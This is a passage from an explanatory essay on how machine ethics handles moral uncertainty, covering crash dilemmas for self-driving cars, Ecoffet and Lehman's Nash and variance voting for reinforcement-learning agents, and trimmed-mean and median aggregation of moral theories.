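Their version of hedonistic utilitarianism shows how much such details can matter. They assumed that children are 10 years old, adults 35 and seniors 60, and that everyone lives to 85. A child therefore has 75 years left and a senior 25, so one child counts exactly as much as three seniors. If everyone lived to 80, the principle would favour the child by 70 years to 60, and if everyone lived to 90, it would favour the seniors by 90 years to 80.

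The test's design also favours the Borda rule. When there are two options and every principle has the same number of delegates, the Borda rule picks whichever option more principles support. That option necessarily scores best, because the test measures success by how many principles a choice respects. Someone who thinks a principle's importance depends on the stakes would reject this measure, since it treats saving one extra life the same as saving four. The experiment therefore compares voting rules without testing any exchange rate.

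*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects to basing a car's ethics on such preferences at all. In its example, a culture places less value on members of a minority, and designers would build that bias into its cars. They could leave race out of the data, but that would be an ethical choice of their own, and the result would no longer reflect the culture. Kuilman and colleagues made a similar choice when they ignored gender, fitness and social status because their principles don't distinguish people in those ways.

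### Does a morally uncertain machine choose differently?

Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, started with data from a 2017 experiment rather than with named moral theories. In the experiment, 99 Dutch car commuters supported or opposed each of 16 transport policies. The policies raised or lowered vehicle tax by €300 a year, commuting time by 20 minutes a day, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by five a year.

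A statistical model sorted the commuters into three classes with different priorities. About 14% cared mainly about tax, 22% cared mainly about travel time, and 65% wanted improvements in everything, especially safety. Martinho and colleagues then imagined two AI systems choosing policies for society. The "morally certain" system used one set of priorities estimated from all the commuters together. The "morally uncertain" system scored each policy separately for the three classes and weighted the scores by class size, which is the MEC formula with population shares in place of credences.

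The two systems ranked the original 16 policies identically. Martinho and colleagues then generated 5,000 random pairs of policies, and the systems disagreed on 85 of them, or 1.7%. In all 85, both systems rated the two policies almost equally. Martinho and colleagues see the disagreements as a sign that moral uncertainty matters, and they generally prefer the uncertain system because three classes explain the commuters' choices better than one.

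But the uncertain system also depends on how the model compares units across classes, which it does by assuming that the random element in people's choices has the same variance in every class. If members of one class choose more consistently than members of another, the model gives their priorities larger numbers, which carry more weight in the total. Their consistency might reflect strong moral concern or just attention to the survey.

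The published scores show that the comparison method can matter more than whether the system is uncertain. Two of the 16 policies reduce both injuries and travel time. One also cuts tax but leads to five more deaths a year, while the other raises tax and leads to five fewer deaths a year.

| Policy | Tax-focused (14%) | Want everything (65%) | Time-focused (22%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
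| Lower tax, more deaths | 1.81 | 3.33 | 4.37 | 3.34 |
| Higher tax, fewer deaths | −2.19 | 4.21 | 3.05 | 3.07 |

The uncertain system chooses the policy with lower tax and more deaths. The tax-focused class is small, but it prefers that policy more than four times as strongly as the largest class prefers the safer one. If the gap between the two policies were the same size for every class, the safer one would win with 65% support. Across all 120 pairs of the original policies, equalizing the gaps reverses the uncertain system's choice ten times, while replacing the uncertain system with the certain one never reverses it.

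These classes consist of people, so combining them isn't quite the same as combining theories that one person finds plausible. Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish moral aggregation from social aggregation. A society whose members are all certain but disagree can have the same percentages as one whose members are all morally uncertain.

The distinction weakens one objection to equalizing scales, the objection that fairness is owed to people, not to theories. The commuters are people, and they could reasonably complain if someone else's priorities counted for more than theirs. Giving each commuter an equal say would favour the policy with fewer deaths.

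The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that programming cars is a social choice that calls for compromise between people who disagree. Keeling replies that even if a policy needs broad acceptance, that acceptance doesn't justify it, because a society could agree on an immoral policy. On his view, designers cannot decide what a car should do only by counting opinions.

### Are crash dilemmas too rare to matter?

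Himmelreich also doubts that cars will face such dilemmas. He argues that a car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful choice can probably avoid the crash, and that a fast car may not have enough control to choose whom to hit.

Keeling answers that an imagined case can be useful even if it never happens. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles take up no space, which isn't true of any real gas, but it still predicts how real gases behave. Similarly, the motorcyclist case suggests that a car's designers should care about the difference between killing and letting die, even if no car ever meets a skidding motorcyclist.

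This is a good defence of trolley cases as evidence about which considerations matter. They are less useful for setting an exchange rate, because people usually have intuitions about which act is worse but not about how much worse it is. If it is permissible to brake in the motorcyclist case, killing one person is at least as bad as allowing five to die. The ratio could still be 6 or 20, and we wouldn't know how either figure compares with the units of another theory.

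The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids make a different objection. They point out that a real car must act on probabilities, while the outcomes in trolley cases are certain, and they regard reasoning about risk as categorically different from reasoning about certain outcomes. Keeling replies that probabilities determine how much weight each possible outcome gets, but designers must still decide how good or bad those outcomes are. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) also denies that the difference is fundamental.

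Keeling concedes more on engineering. Modern driving software often relies on neural networks, which learn from data and don't follow explicit moral rules. A car may also lack information about how many people a crash would involve. Keeling considers this a decisive objection to algorithms that take a trolley case as input and return the permitted actions. The objection applies equally to a car designed to calculate expected moral value during a crash. MEC could still help engineers decide what to reward or penalize during development, which is closer to the role Keeling sees for moral theory.

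Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* argues that crash dilemmas have distracted experts from design choices that matter far more morally. Many of these choices concern ordinary driving, such as how hard to brake near a crossing when a pedestrian might step out. Evans and colleagues report that about 1.35 million people die on the world's roads each year. The most optimistic forecasts they cite predict that automated cars will prevent 90% of accidents. If deaths fell by a similar share, about 135,000 people would still die each year. Few of those deaths would involve a trolley-style choice, but cars' speed and the distance they keep from others would affect who was at risk.

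Normalization matters in ordinary driving too, though its effect is usually gradual. Suppose a car is passing between a cyclist and a lorry, and x is its position, from 0 beside the cyclist to 1 beside the lorry. The risk to the cyclist is proportional to (1 − x)², and the risk to the passengers is proportional to x². Designers have equal credence in a theory that counts only the cyclist's risk and one that counts only the passengers'. If one unit on the cyclist's theory counts as r units on the passengers' theory, MEC minimizes

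x² + r(1 − x)²

The best position is x = r / (1 + r), so the car drives in the middle when r is 1 and two-thirds of the way towards the lorry when r is 2. Doubling the rate from 1 to 2 moves the car by only a sixth of the available space. In the motorcyclist case, by contrast, a small change near the threshold decides who dies. But the car's shift cuts the cyclist's risk by 56% and raises the passengers' risk by 78%.

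Range normalization within the decision would put the car in the middle even if the largest possible risk to the passengers were a hundred times the largest possible risk to the cyclist.

Designers also make this choice for every car that runs their software. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) calls this a compound decision, because one policy covers hundreds or thousands of similar situations. A difference in risk too small to notice on one trip can therefore change how many cyclists and passengers are injured across a fleet.

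A policy can also change how people behave. Goodall describes a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Hitting the one with the helmet would probably do less harm in that crash. But if motorcyclists learned that cars were programmed this way, some might stop wearing helmets, and the policy could cause more injuries than it prevented.

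## How do reinforcement-learning agents combine several ethical reward functions?

Engineers who build driving software from neural networks decide what to reward in training, though they cannot write a moral theory into the software line by line. In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action, which leads with some probability to a new state (Knoks and Slavkovik 2026, *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*). A reward function assigns each such step a number, which can be negative. By trial and error, the agent learns a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

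Many researchers treat moral good and evil as further goals that a reward function can express. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss an early example by David Abel, James MacGlashan and Michael Littman called "Cake or Death", in which a machine is uncertain whether the ethical act is to bake three people a cake or to kill them. Baking has a reward of 1 if baking is right, and killing has a reward of 3 if killing is right. The machine can ask a companion which is right before it acts, and the best policy is to do so. If there is nobody to ask, the two possibilities are equally likely and the wrong act has no reward, then the expected reward is 1.5 for killing and 0.5 for baking. The machine then kills the three people because killing was assigned the larger number.

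Ecoffet and Lehman, then at Uber's AI lab, tried to remove this dependence on arbitrary numbers. They described their algorithms as the first concrete implementation of moral uncertainty in machine learning.

### One choiceworthiness function for each theory

The agent has a choiceworthiness function Wᵢ(s, a, s′) for each moral theory i instead of a reward function. Wᵢ scores taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′. Each theory also has a credence Cᵢ. The designers set the credences, perhaps from their own beliefs or from a survey, and the agent never revises them.

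Philosophers usually apply moral uncertainty to options such as saving a life. A robot chooses among much smaller actions, such as turning a joint by three degrees, and these matter morally because of where they lead. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore give each theory a value function, which adds up its scores for the present step and all later ones:

Qᵢ(s, a) = E[Wᵢ(step 0) + Wᵢ(step 1) + Wᵢ(step 2) + …]

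The agent takes action a in state s at step 0, then follows its policy π, which is the compromise between all the theories. The utilitarian value of an action therefore depends partly on how deontology influences the agent's later actions. A theory that prioritizes the present over the future could give the later terms less weight, but in the experiments they all count in full.

The obvious way to train an agent on several ethical reward functions is to maximize expected choiceworthiness (MEC), using the credence-weighted sum of the theories' choiceworthiness values, Σᵢ Cᵢ × Wᵢ, as an ordinary reward. Ecoffet and Lehman tested this on the classic trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it towards one bystander. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while deontology counts only harm that the agent causes.

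| | Switch (one harmed) | Do nothing (X harmed) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |
| "Boosted" deontology | −10 | 0 |

The boosted version of deontology is the same theory with its scores in smaller units. With ten people on the track, an agent following MEC should switch if its credence in utilitarianism is above 10% when deontology has its original scores, or above about 53% when it has the boosted ones. The trained agents' choices depended on scale in the same way.

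Ecoffet and Lehman think there is no fact about which version is correct. They want each theory's influence to depend on its credence, not on the size of its numbers, a principle they call proportional say. Where some theories share a scale, they suggest first combining those into one theory using MEC, then treating it as a single voter. This kind of merging changed the verdict in the earlier example of two nearly opposed versions of one outlook.

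One simple way to give each theory influence in proportion to its credence is to draw a theory at random at each step, with probabilities equal to the credences, and follow it. Ecoffet and Lehman reject this rule for two reasons. First, it ignores good compromises. Suppose each of two theories has a favourite action that it scores at 100 and the other scores at 0, while both score a third action at 99. The rule would never choose the third action. Second, the rule is dangerous when the agent acts many times. If a theory with 0.1% credence favours shutting down the internet for ever, an agent that draws a theory at each of a thousand steps has a 63% chance of doing so.

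### Nash voting

The first algorithm, Nash voting, turns each theory into a separate voting agent with its own neural network. The agents start each episode with equal budgets. At each step, every agent casts a positive or negative vote of any size on each available action. Each vote reduces the agent's budget by the vote's absolute size, so a vote of −2 uses up as much as a vote of 2. The program multiplies each vote by the credence of the agent's theory, adds up the results for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

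Ecoffet and Lehman give an example from the middle of an episode, when the two theories have different amounts left:

| | Credence | Budget | Vote on doing nothing | Vote on switching | Cost | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 20% | 3.5 | 1 | −2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Theory 2 | 80% | 2.1 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Doing nothing gets 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2, and switching gets −0.4 + 0.8 = 0.4, so the agent switches.

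Training rewards each voting agent only for its own theory's choiceworthiness. If training settles, it should reach a Nash equilibrium, where no voting agent could do better for its theory by changing only its own votes. Unlike the Nash bargaining solution, a Nash equilibrium can leave everyone worse off than another available outcome would, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Ecoffet and Lehman accept that Nash voting therefore does not always satisfy the Pareto condition.

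Credence multiplies the votes, not the budgets. This matters if costs are quadratic, so that a vote of size v costs v². Suppose the budgets were instead set equal to the credences, at 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology. Utilitarianism's budget would buy a vote of √0.6 ≈ 0.77 and deontology's a vote of √0.4 ≈ 0.63, so the agent would switch. But if the designers distinguished two variants of deontology, each with 20% credence and opposed to switching, each variant's budget would buy a vote of about 0.45. Their combined vote of 0.89 would exceed utilitarianism's 0.77, and the agent would do nothing. Multiplying the votes by credence avoids this problem as long as the variants agree.

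### Variance voting

In Nash voting, a voting agent can vote tactically, putting all its votes on one action even if its theory scores another almost as highly. Variance voting prevents this by requiring a theory's votes to be its Q values with a constant subtracted for each state and the result divided by a fixed number, which keeps the relative gaps between actions the same.

Ecoffet and Lehman derive the rest from the budget. Suppose that a vote's cost is its square and that the sequence of states is fixed. The constant that makes the votes cheapest is the theory's mean value in that state, because squared distances are smallest when one measures them from the mean. The votes then have the most influence if the divisor is as small as the budget allows, and that turns out to be the square root of the theory's average variance. The policy is to take the action a that maximizes

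Σᵢ Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / √(σᵢ² + ε)

Here μᵢ(s) is theory i's mean value over the k actions available in state s, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero when a theory is indifferent between all actions. The variance is an average over the states that the agent visits:

σᵢ² = average over s of [(1/k) × Σₐ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))²]

The derivation is less neutral than it looks, because it depends on charging the square of each vote. Nash voting in the main experiments charges the absolute size instead. The constant that minimizes the total charge would then be the median, and the same reasoning would give median-deviation normalization.

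Averaging over states makes this a form of broad normalization. In an example from Ecoffet and Lehman, theory 1 values doing nothing at 1 and switching at −2, while theory 2 values them at 0 and 1. The standard deviations in this state are 1.5 and 0.5. Dividing by those would produce a majority vote, as narrow normalization always does with two options. But the variances averaged over states are 4 and 1, so the agent divides by their square roots, 2 and 1. Theory 1's votes are then 0.75 for doing nothing and −0.75 for switching, and theory 2's are −0.5 and 0.5. Because the stakes in this state are fairly high for theory 1, it prevails with any credence above 40%, though it loses with 20%.

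A second neural network for each theory estimates the average variance. This estimate must depend on the credences, because they affect the policy and therefore which states the agent reaches. Ecoffet and Lehman train the networks under many different credences, so designers can change the credences later without retraining the agent.

### Why the agent must learn from what it will really do

Two standard algorithms for learning Q are Q-learning and SARSA (short for "state, action, reward, state, action"). After each step, Q-learning adds the step's score to the highest value available in the next state, while SARSA adds it to the value of the action the agent actually takes next.

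Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will take the highest-valued action at every later step. With one reward function this is reasonable, because the agent will eventually act that way. When several ethical theories vote on each action, each theory's Q-learner assumes that its highest-valued action will win every later vote, even though other theories may outvote it. Ecoffet and Lehman call this the illusion of control. They test it with a trolley problem in which the agent can stop the trolley by pushing a large man onto the track, but must first lie to a guard who protects him.

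In this example with invented numbers, five people are on the track and a unit counts the same in both theories. Utilitarianism scores the push at −1, the crash at −5 and the lie at 0. Deontology scores the push at −4, the crash at 0 and the lie at −1. Let p be the credence in utilitarianism.

With Q-learning, the utilitarian value of lying is −1, assuming that a push will follow, and the value of not lying is −5. The deontological value of lying is −1, assuming that no push will follow, and the value of not lying is 0. If p is the agent's credence in utilitarianism, the agent lies when 4p is greater than 1 − p, which means p is above 20%. Once past the guard, it pushes only when 4p is greater than 4(1 − p), which means p is above 50%. If p is between 20% and 50%, the agent lies and then lets the trolley hit five people. Doing nothing would have been just as good on utilitarianism and better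 on deontology.

With SARSA, both sets of values reflect what will happen after the lie. If p is 40%, the agent would not push, so lying has a utilitarian value of −5, the same as not lying. Only the deontological values of the two options differ, so the agent doesn't lie. The agent lies and then pushes only if 4p is greater than 5(1 − p), which means p must be above about 56%.

In the gridworld experiment, the Q-learning agent often lied without pushing. The SARSA agent rarely did, and Ecoffet and Lehman attribute those cases to minor instability in training.

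In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built an agent from subagents that each had their own reward function. A central program added up the subagents' Q values for each action and chose the action with the highest sum. The whole agent learned the best policy for the summed rewards if the subagents used SARSA, but not if they used Q-learning.

Once the variances stop changing, a variance-voting agent behaves like an ordinary agent trained on the single reward Σᵢ (Cᵢ / σᵢ) × Wᵢ, provided that all the theories discount the future in the same way. This is MEC with an exchange rate at which one unit on theory 1 counts as σ₂ / σ₁ units on theory 2. Variance voting therefore meets the Pareto condition, as MEC does. The designers set the exchange rate only indirectly, by choosing the environment that determines it.

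### When the scales never settle

The variances may keep changing, however, because they depend on which states the agent visits, and those in turn depend on the variances. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case with two theories, each with 50% credence. The agent first goes left or right, then makes a second choice on which both theories agree.

| First choice | Value on theory 1 | Value on theory 2 | Second gap, theory 1 | Second gap, theory 2 |
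|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 100 | 4 | 20 |
| Right | 100 | 0 | 20 | 4 |

With two options, the variance is the square of half the gap between their values. The first choice has a variance of 2,500 on both theories. If the agent goes left, the second choice has a variance of 4 on theory 1 and 100 on theory 2, so the averages are 1,252 and 1,300. Theory 1 has the smaller divisor, so it narrowly wins the first vote and sends the agent right. On the right, the variances are swapped, so theory 2 wins and sends the agent left again. Training cycles forever because each theory's win gives the other theory the smaller divisor.

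An agent that went left half the time would be in equilibrium. Ecoffet and Lehman outline an algorithm, Variance-PG, that could learn such a random policy. They did not test it, but they conjecture that it would always converge. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues rank moral theories instead of giving them credences, and they exclude random policies partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. Ecoffet and Lehman's objection to drawing theories at random has less force against Variance-PG, because the agent would randomize only when the votes were balanced.

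Broad normalization already has the problem that the moral scale changes with the agent's circumstances. The problem is worse for a reinforcement-learning agent, because it chooses many of its own circumstances.

### Stakes and compromise on the trolley tracks

The experiments used gridworlds, simple simulations on a small board of squares. The trolley moves right at each time step, and the agent can move up, down, left or right. If the agent is standing on the switch when the trolley reaches the fork, the trolley turns towards the bystander. The number of people on the main track, X, varied from 1 to 10 between episodes and could be a fraction. After 10 million steps of training, Ecoffet and Lehman mapped what the agent did for 300 values of X and 300 ways of dividing credence between the theories.

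In the classic problem, the Nash voting agent switched if utilitarianism had more credence than deontology and did nothing if it had less, regardless of X, the number of people the trolley would otherwise hit. This is because the episode has only one decision, so the two theories' voting agents have no reason to save any of their budgets and spend everything.

When each episode contained two trolley problems in a row, with a single budget for both and a new X drawn for the second, a voting agent could save its budget if the first problem was unimportant according to its theory. The first decision became partly sensitive to the stakes, but the boundary between switching and doing nothing was jagged because training was unstable.

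Variance voting was sensitive to the stakes even with a single decision, and a simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each episode is one choice between switching and doing nothing, with X equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 10. The average variance is 6.75 on utilitarianism and 0.25 on deontology, which gives divisors of about 2.6 and 0.5. Switching then requires 84% credence in utilitarianism when two people are on the track, but only 37% when there are ten. The thresholds in the actual gridworlds differ because those have many other states, with four actions in each.

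The second experiment, the double trolley problem, added an option, so the agent can push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two bystanders or do nothing.

| | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Apart from small artefacts, the Nash voting agent never chose switching, even though switching looks like a natural compromise when X is large. It is then nearly the best option under utilitarianism and not far from the best under deontology.

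When there are two theories and one decision, the theory with more credence can always get its favourite option under Nash voting. Suppose utilitarianism has 60% credence and its voting agent spends its whole budget of 1 on pushing, which adds 0.6 to that option's total. The other theory's agent has 0.4 to spend after weighting. Whether it votes against pushing, for another option or both, it can close the gap by at most 0.4, so pushing stays ahead by at least 0.2. After 10 million steps of training, Nash voting therefore gives the same result as My Favourite Theory.

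The method did better when the voting agents didn't know which theory their opponents represented. In this version, Ecoffet and Lehman randomly assigned each voting agent during training to utilitarianism, deontology or an "altered deontology" that scored pushing at −1 and switching at −4. They included the altered theory to make opponents' votes harder to predict, and don't present it as a real ethical theory. When they then tested utilitarianism against ordinary deontology, the agent sometimes switched. This supports their diagnosis that tactical voting was partly to blame, but it also means that the agent's moral choices depended on training against a theory that nobody holds.

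Variance voting chose the compromise of switching over a range of credences that widened as the number of people on the track (X) grew. In the simplified calculation, the agent switches when its credence in utilitarianism is between 57% and 80% with three people on the track, and between 14% and 80% with ten.

### The doomsday option

Variance voting did worse in the third experiment, which returned to the classic problem and added an action that triggers a "doomsday" event and harms many people. Both theories rank this action last, and the agent never chose it. But adding it made the agent do nothing in many cases where it would otherwise have switched, so variance voting violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

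The effect is easy to work out by hand for a single state with ten people on the track:

| | Switch | Do nothing | Doomsday | Standard deviation without doomsday | Standard deviation with doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −10 | −300 | 4.5 | 138.9 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Switching scores 9 points higher than doing nothing under utilitarianism and 1 point lower under deontology. Without the doomsday option, the standard deviations are 4.5 and 0.5, so both gaps equal 2 standard deviations. The agent therefore switches if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%.

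With doomsday, the mean score is −103.7 on utilitarianism and −3.67 on deontology. The gap between switching and doing nothing shrinks to 9/138.9 ≈ 0.065 standard deviations on utilitarianism and 1/4.5 ≈ 0.222 on deontology. Switching now requires

p × 0.065 > (1 − p) × 0.222

so p must be above about 77%. An agent with 60% credence in utilitarianism would switch if the doomsday option didn't exist, harming one person. With the option available, it lets the trolley hit ten.

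Ecoffet and Lehman average each theory's variance over states, so the boundaries in their experiment differ from these. Averaging doesn't remove the problem and can make the shift larger. If each episode is a single choice and X is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 10, the threshold for ten people rises from 37% to 78% when doomsday becomes available. The first figure is below 50% because ten people is a high-stakes case by the standards of the classic problem. Doomsday raises the threshold because it is so much worse that the variation in X hardly affects the average variance.

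Broad normalization protects against irrelevant options only if the agent keeps its existing scale when a new option appears. The agent in the third experiment lacked this protection because it learned its variances in a world where doomsday was possible in every episode. If an agent learned its scale in the classic problem and kept that scale after finding a doomsday button, it would choose between switching and doing nothing as before. The protection therefore depends on when the agent stops updating its scale, and a designer might find it hard to justify stopping before the agent encounters the button if the button is a real feature of the world.

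Both the size and the direction of the shift depend on two numbers that the experimenters set by hand. If deontology scored doomsday at about −33 instead of −10, both theories' scales would shrink by the same proportion and the one-state threshold would stay at 50%. At −100, switching would require only 25% credence in utilitarianism. It is hard to say why any one of these figures would be the correct deontological score for causing a catastrophe, but the choice among them determines how many people the trolley hits.

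Since both theories rank doomsday last, the designers could remove it from the calculation. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt made a similar suggestion for bargaining. Ecoffet and Lehman consider this remedy fragile, because if the designers gave even a tiny credence to a third theory that favoured doomsday, the option would no longer be worst on every theory and would have to be put back. They also mention counting only the actions that the current policy takes, but leave this to future work.

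The doomsday option didn't affect Nash voting, because the majority theory's voting agent can still put its whole budget on its favourite even when there is a third option that is unacceptable under both theories. But Nash voting is still insensitive to stakes and compromise. Ecoffet and Lehman don't recommend either algorithm over the other. They suspect that any voting method will involve some trade-off of this kind, because of impossibility results such as Arrow's theorem.

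### How much can trolley gridworlds show?

The hand calculations confirm that these weaknesses come from the methods themselves, so the small size of the gridworlds is no reason to doubt them. There is much less evidence that the algorithms can be trained reliably. Each map comes from a single training run. Where training was unstable, Ecoffet and Lehman published the map they thought best represented the equilibrium and put the others in an appendix. Nash voting was so unstable on two double trolley problems in a row that they couldn't tell whether an equilibrium existed.

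The gridworlds also leave out most of what makes ethical decisions difficult for a machine. The program is given the number of people on each track, the effect of every action and whether a push counts as harm that the agent caused. A robot in a home would have to recognize bodily harm, distress or a broken promise from its sensors before it could score them under any theory. Ecoffet and Lehman consider building such reward functions a substantial challenge in itself, and they suggest starting by adding scores for the characters' welfare and rights to existing video games. Others have since built tests for agents that make moral decisions in sequence, such as the benchmark *MoralityGym* (2026).

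Writing deontology as a sum of scores is a moral assumption too. If a lie scores −1 and a push −4, then five lies are worse than pushing a man in front of a trolley, which few deontologists would accept. Knoks and Slavkovik argue more generally that moral reasons come in different kinds and should be more than numbers that can always be added. They think using several reward functions partly solves this, because an action can then be good in one respect and bad in another. But they count an action as morally right only if it belongs to the best policy for a moral reward function. Switching in the double trolley problem isn't the best action on either theory, so an agent that switches as a compromise is certain to act wrongly by that standard. Someone who accepts moral uncertainty can reply that the agent doesn't know which theory is true, and that switching avoids the risk of doing something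 much worse.

Adding up scores also hides how they vary between episodes. Q is an average over possible futures, so a policy that is almost always harmless but occasionally disastrous can have a high value. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) argues that when violations cannot be undone, an agent that is ethical only on average is not ethical. The trolley gridworlds don't raise this problem, because each action in them has only one possible result.

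Fixed credences are another simplification. They suit an experiment that compares voting methods, but Szabo and Modgil would lower the credence in utilitarianism whenever an agent cannot predict consequences well. Ecoffet and Lehman hope that agents will one day revise their own credences from experience. An agent could not do this in a trolley gridworld, because it learns what happens to the people on the tracks but not whether saving them was right.

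Ecoffet and Lehman also acknowledge that their approach assumes that some theories cannot share a scale. If a common scale is merely hard to find, they suggest asking human experts what an agent should do in various cases of moral uncertainty and inferring the exchange rate from the answers. In the classic problem, an expert might think that an agent with equal credence in both theories should switch to save four people but not three. This would imply that one unit on deontology counts as much as between two and three units on utilitarianism. A designer could then train the agent with MEC, and adding a doomsday button would not change when it switched.

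## Have later AI methods removed the dependence on scale?

Variance voting lets an option that nobody wants change the verdict, and Nash voting is often insensitive to the stakes. Szabo and colleagues instead leave the theories' scores unchanged but limit how much an extreme score can count. They treat moral theories as voters and combine their scores with a social welfare functional, a rule from welfare economics that turns everyone's scores for the options into a single ranking. MEC is one such rule, since expected choiceworthiness is an average weighted by credence. One outlier can shift an average a lot, so statisticians often discard the highest and lowest values or use the median instead. Szabo and colleagues adapt both remedies to theories with different credences.

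### Discarding extreme scores

To calculate an option's trimmed mean, the agent ranks the theories by the scores they give it. Starting from the lowest score, she discards theories as long as their total credence stays within a chosen limit, k. She does the same from the highest score, then averages the remaining scores.

Suppose the firefighting robot has credence in three theories, and k is 10%:

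| Room | Utilitarianism (55%) | Moderate duty theory (40%) | Extreme duty theory (5%) | MEC | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | −4 | −10,000 | −502.15 | −2.26 |
| Right | −2 | −3 | −1,000 | −52.3 | −2.42 |

Under MEC, the robot goes right because of the extreme theory. Under the trimmed mean, it goes left, because the extreme theory scores both rooms lower than any other theory does and has only 5% credence, so it is discarded. Multiplying the extreme theory's scores by a million would not change the result under the trimmed mean.

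The moderate theory's units still matter. If they were half as large, its scores would be −8 and −6, and the right room would win with −3.68 against −3.95. Trimming keeps the extreme theory from dominating the result, but the remaining theories still need an exchange rate.

The median depends on even more. An option's weighted median is the score with at most half of the credence in theories that score the option lower and at most half in theories that score it higher. If one theory has most of the credence, its score is always the median and the units don't matter. If there are three theories and none has a majority, the median is the middle score:

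| Option | Theory 1 (40%) | Theory 2 (35%) | Theory 3 (25%) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

B wins. Doubling theory 3's scores raises A's median to 4, and A wins. Adding 2 to both of theory 3's scores has the same effect, although adding a constant to a theory's scores never changes MEC's choice when credences are fixed. The median therefore requires the theories to share a zero point as well as a unit. Szabo and colleagues assume both and say MEC does too, but MEC requires only a shared unit.

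Their main results concern fanaticism. They call a rule k-fanatical if, for any initial set of theories and options, one can add theories with a total credence of at most k that dictate the ranking. They prove that MEC is k-fanatical for every k, however small. So is maximin, which considers only each option's lowest score. The trimmed mean resists added theories only if their total credence is within its limit, and the median is never fanatical.

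A fixed limit creates a sharp threshold. With k at 10%, an extreme theory with 10% credence has no influence, while one with 11% counts in full and can control the decision. Discarding whole theories can also violate the Pareto condition:

| Option | Theory 1 (10%) | Theory 2 (15%) | Theory 3 (75%) | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1,000 | −120 | 0 | −20 |
| B | −90 | −100 | 1 | −23.25 |

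A wins even though every theory ranks B above A. A's lowest score comes from Theory 1, which has little enough credence to be discarded. B's lowest score comes from Theory 2, which has too much, so the agent discards nothing for B. The agent could avoid this by removing exactly 10% of the credence from each end of an option's range of scores, splitting a theory's credence where necessary.

Szabo and colleagues concede that when one theory has more than half the credence, the median ignores all the others, no matter how much is at stake. They expect moderate trimming to be the best compromise but don't say how much to trim, so a designer would have to justify a value for the trimming parameter k as well as a common scale.

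### Credences that depend on the context

Szabo and Modgil change the credences instead. They give each theory a reliability factor between 0 and 1 for each option. The agent either multiplies its original credence in the theory by this factor or takes the smaller of the two, then rescales the results to sum to one. In the burning hospital example, utilitarianism gets a lower factor for the insulin than for the patient, because the robot cannot predict how long the blockade will last.

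Suppose the robot starts with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a duty-based theory, and utilitarianism has a factor of 0.1 for the insulin. When the robot evaluates the insulin, its credence in utilitarianism falls to 13% under the first method and 20% under the second. When it evaluates the patient, that credence stays at 60%. Unfamiliar situations can lower credence in rule-based theories in the same way, for example when a ban on vehicles in a park would keep out an ambulance.

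If a forecast is poor, it may be better to correct the forecast than to doubt the theory. If the blockade might end soon, the insulin will save fewer lives in expectation, so its utilitarian score should already be lower.

MEC can violate the Pareto condition with such credences. Szabo and Modgil, who call the condition the weak Pareto principle, prove that the same is true of a broad class of comparison methods. A method belongs to this class if, whenever option A's score under one theory is higher than option B's score under another, some choice of credences for the two options makes A win. They prove that MEC belongs to the class. The trimmed mean and the median also belong, because one can put nearly all of A's credence in the first theory and nearly all of B's in the second.

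In their example, the robot has 60% credence in a utilitarianism that calculates the consequences of each act. It has 40% credence in a two-level version, which follows a moral rule where it has one and calculates consequences otherwise. The first theory scores the insulin at 1 and the patient at 0, and the two-level theory scores them at 4 and 3, so both rank the insulin one unit higher. The credences stay at 60% and 40% for the insulin, because both theories rely on the same poor forecast. For the patient, credence in the two-level theory rises to 87%, because it has a simple rule to follow. The patient's credence-weighted score is therefore 2.61, compared with 2.2 for the insulin.

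Their comparison with Simpson's paradox uses admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In their account, each department admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the university overall admitted men at a higher rate because more women applied to departments that were harder to get into. The overall rates for men and women averaged over different mixes of departments, just as the two rooms' totals average over different mixes of theories.

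But a moral theory's zero may be arbitrary, unlike an admission rate of zero, which means that nobody got in. Moving the zero reverses the verdict here too. If we subtract 3 from both of the two-level theory's scores, the insulin wins by 1 to 0.

Szabo and Modgil suggest that a language-model assistant could learn context-dependent credences through conversation. In their example, an assistant helps Sally choose between holidays in Malaga and Lanzarote. She prefers Malaga for its smaller carbon footprint, and the assistant reminds her that she has previously prioritized good-value hotels. She replies that cost matters less this time because she will hardly be in the hotel. Such a conversation could reveal which consideration she thinks should prevail, but it would not by itself separate her credences from her exchange rate.

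### Reward functions as moral reasons

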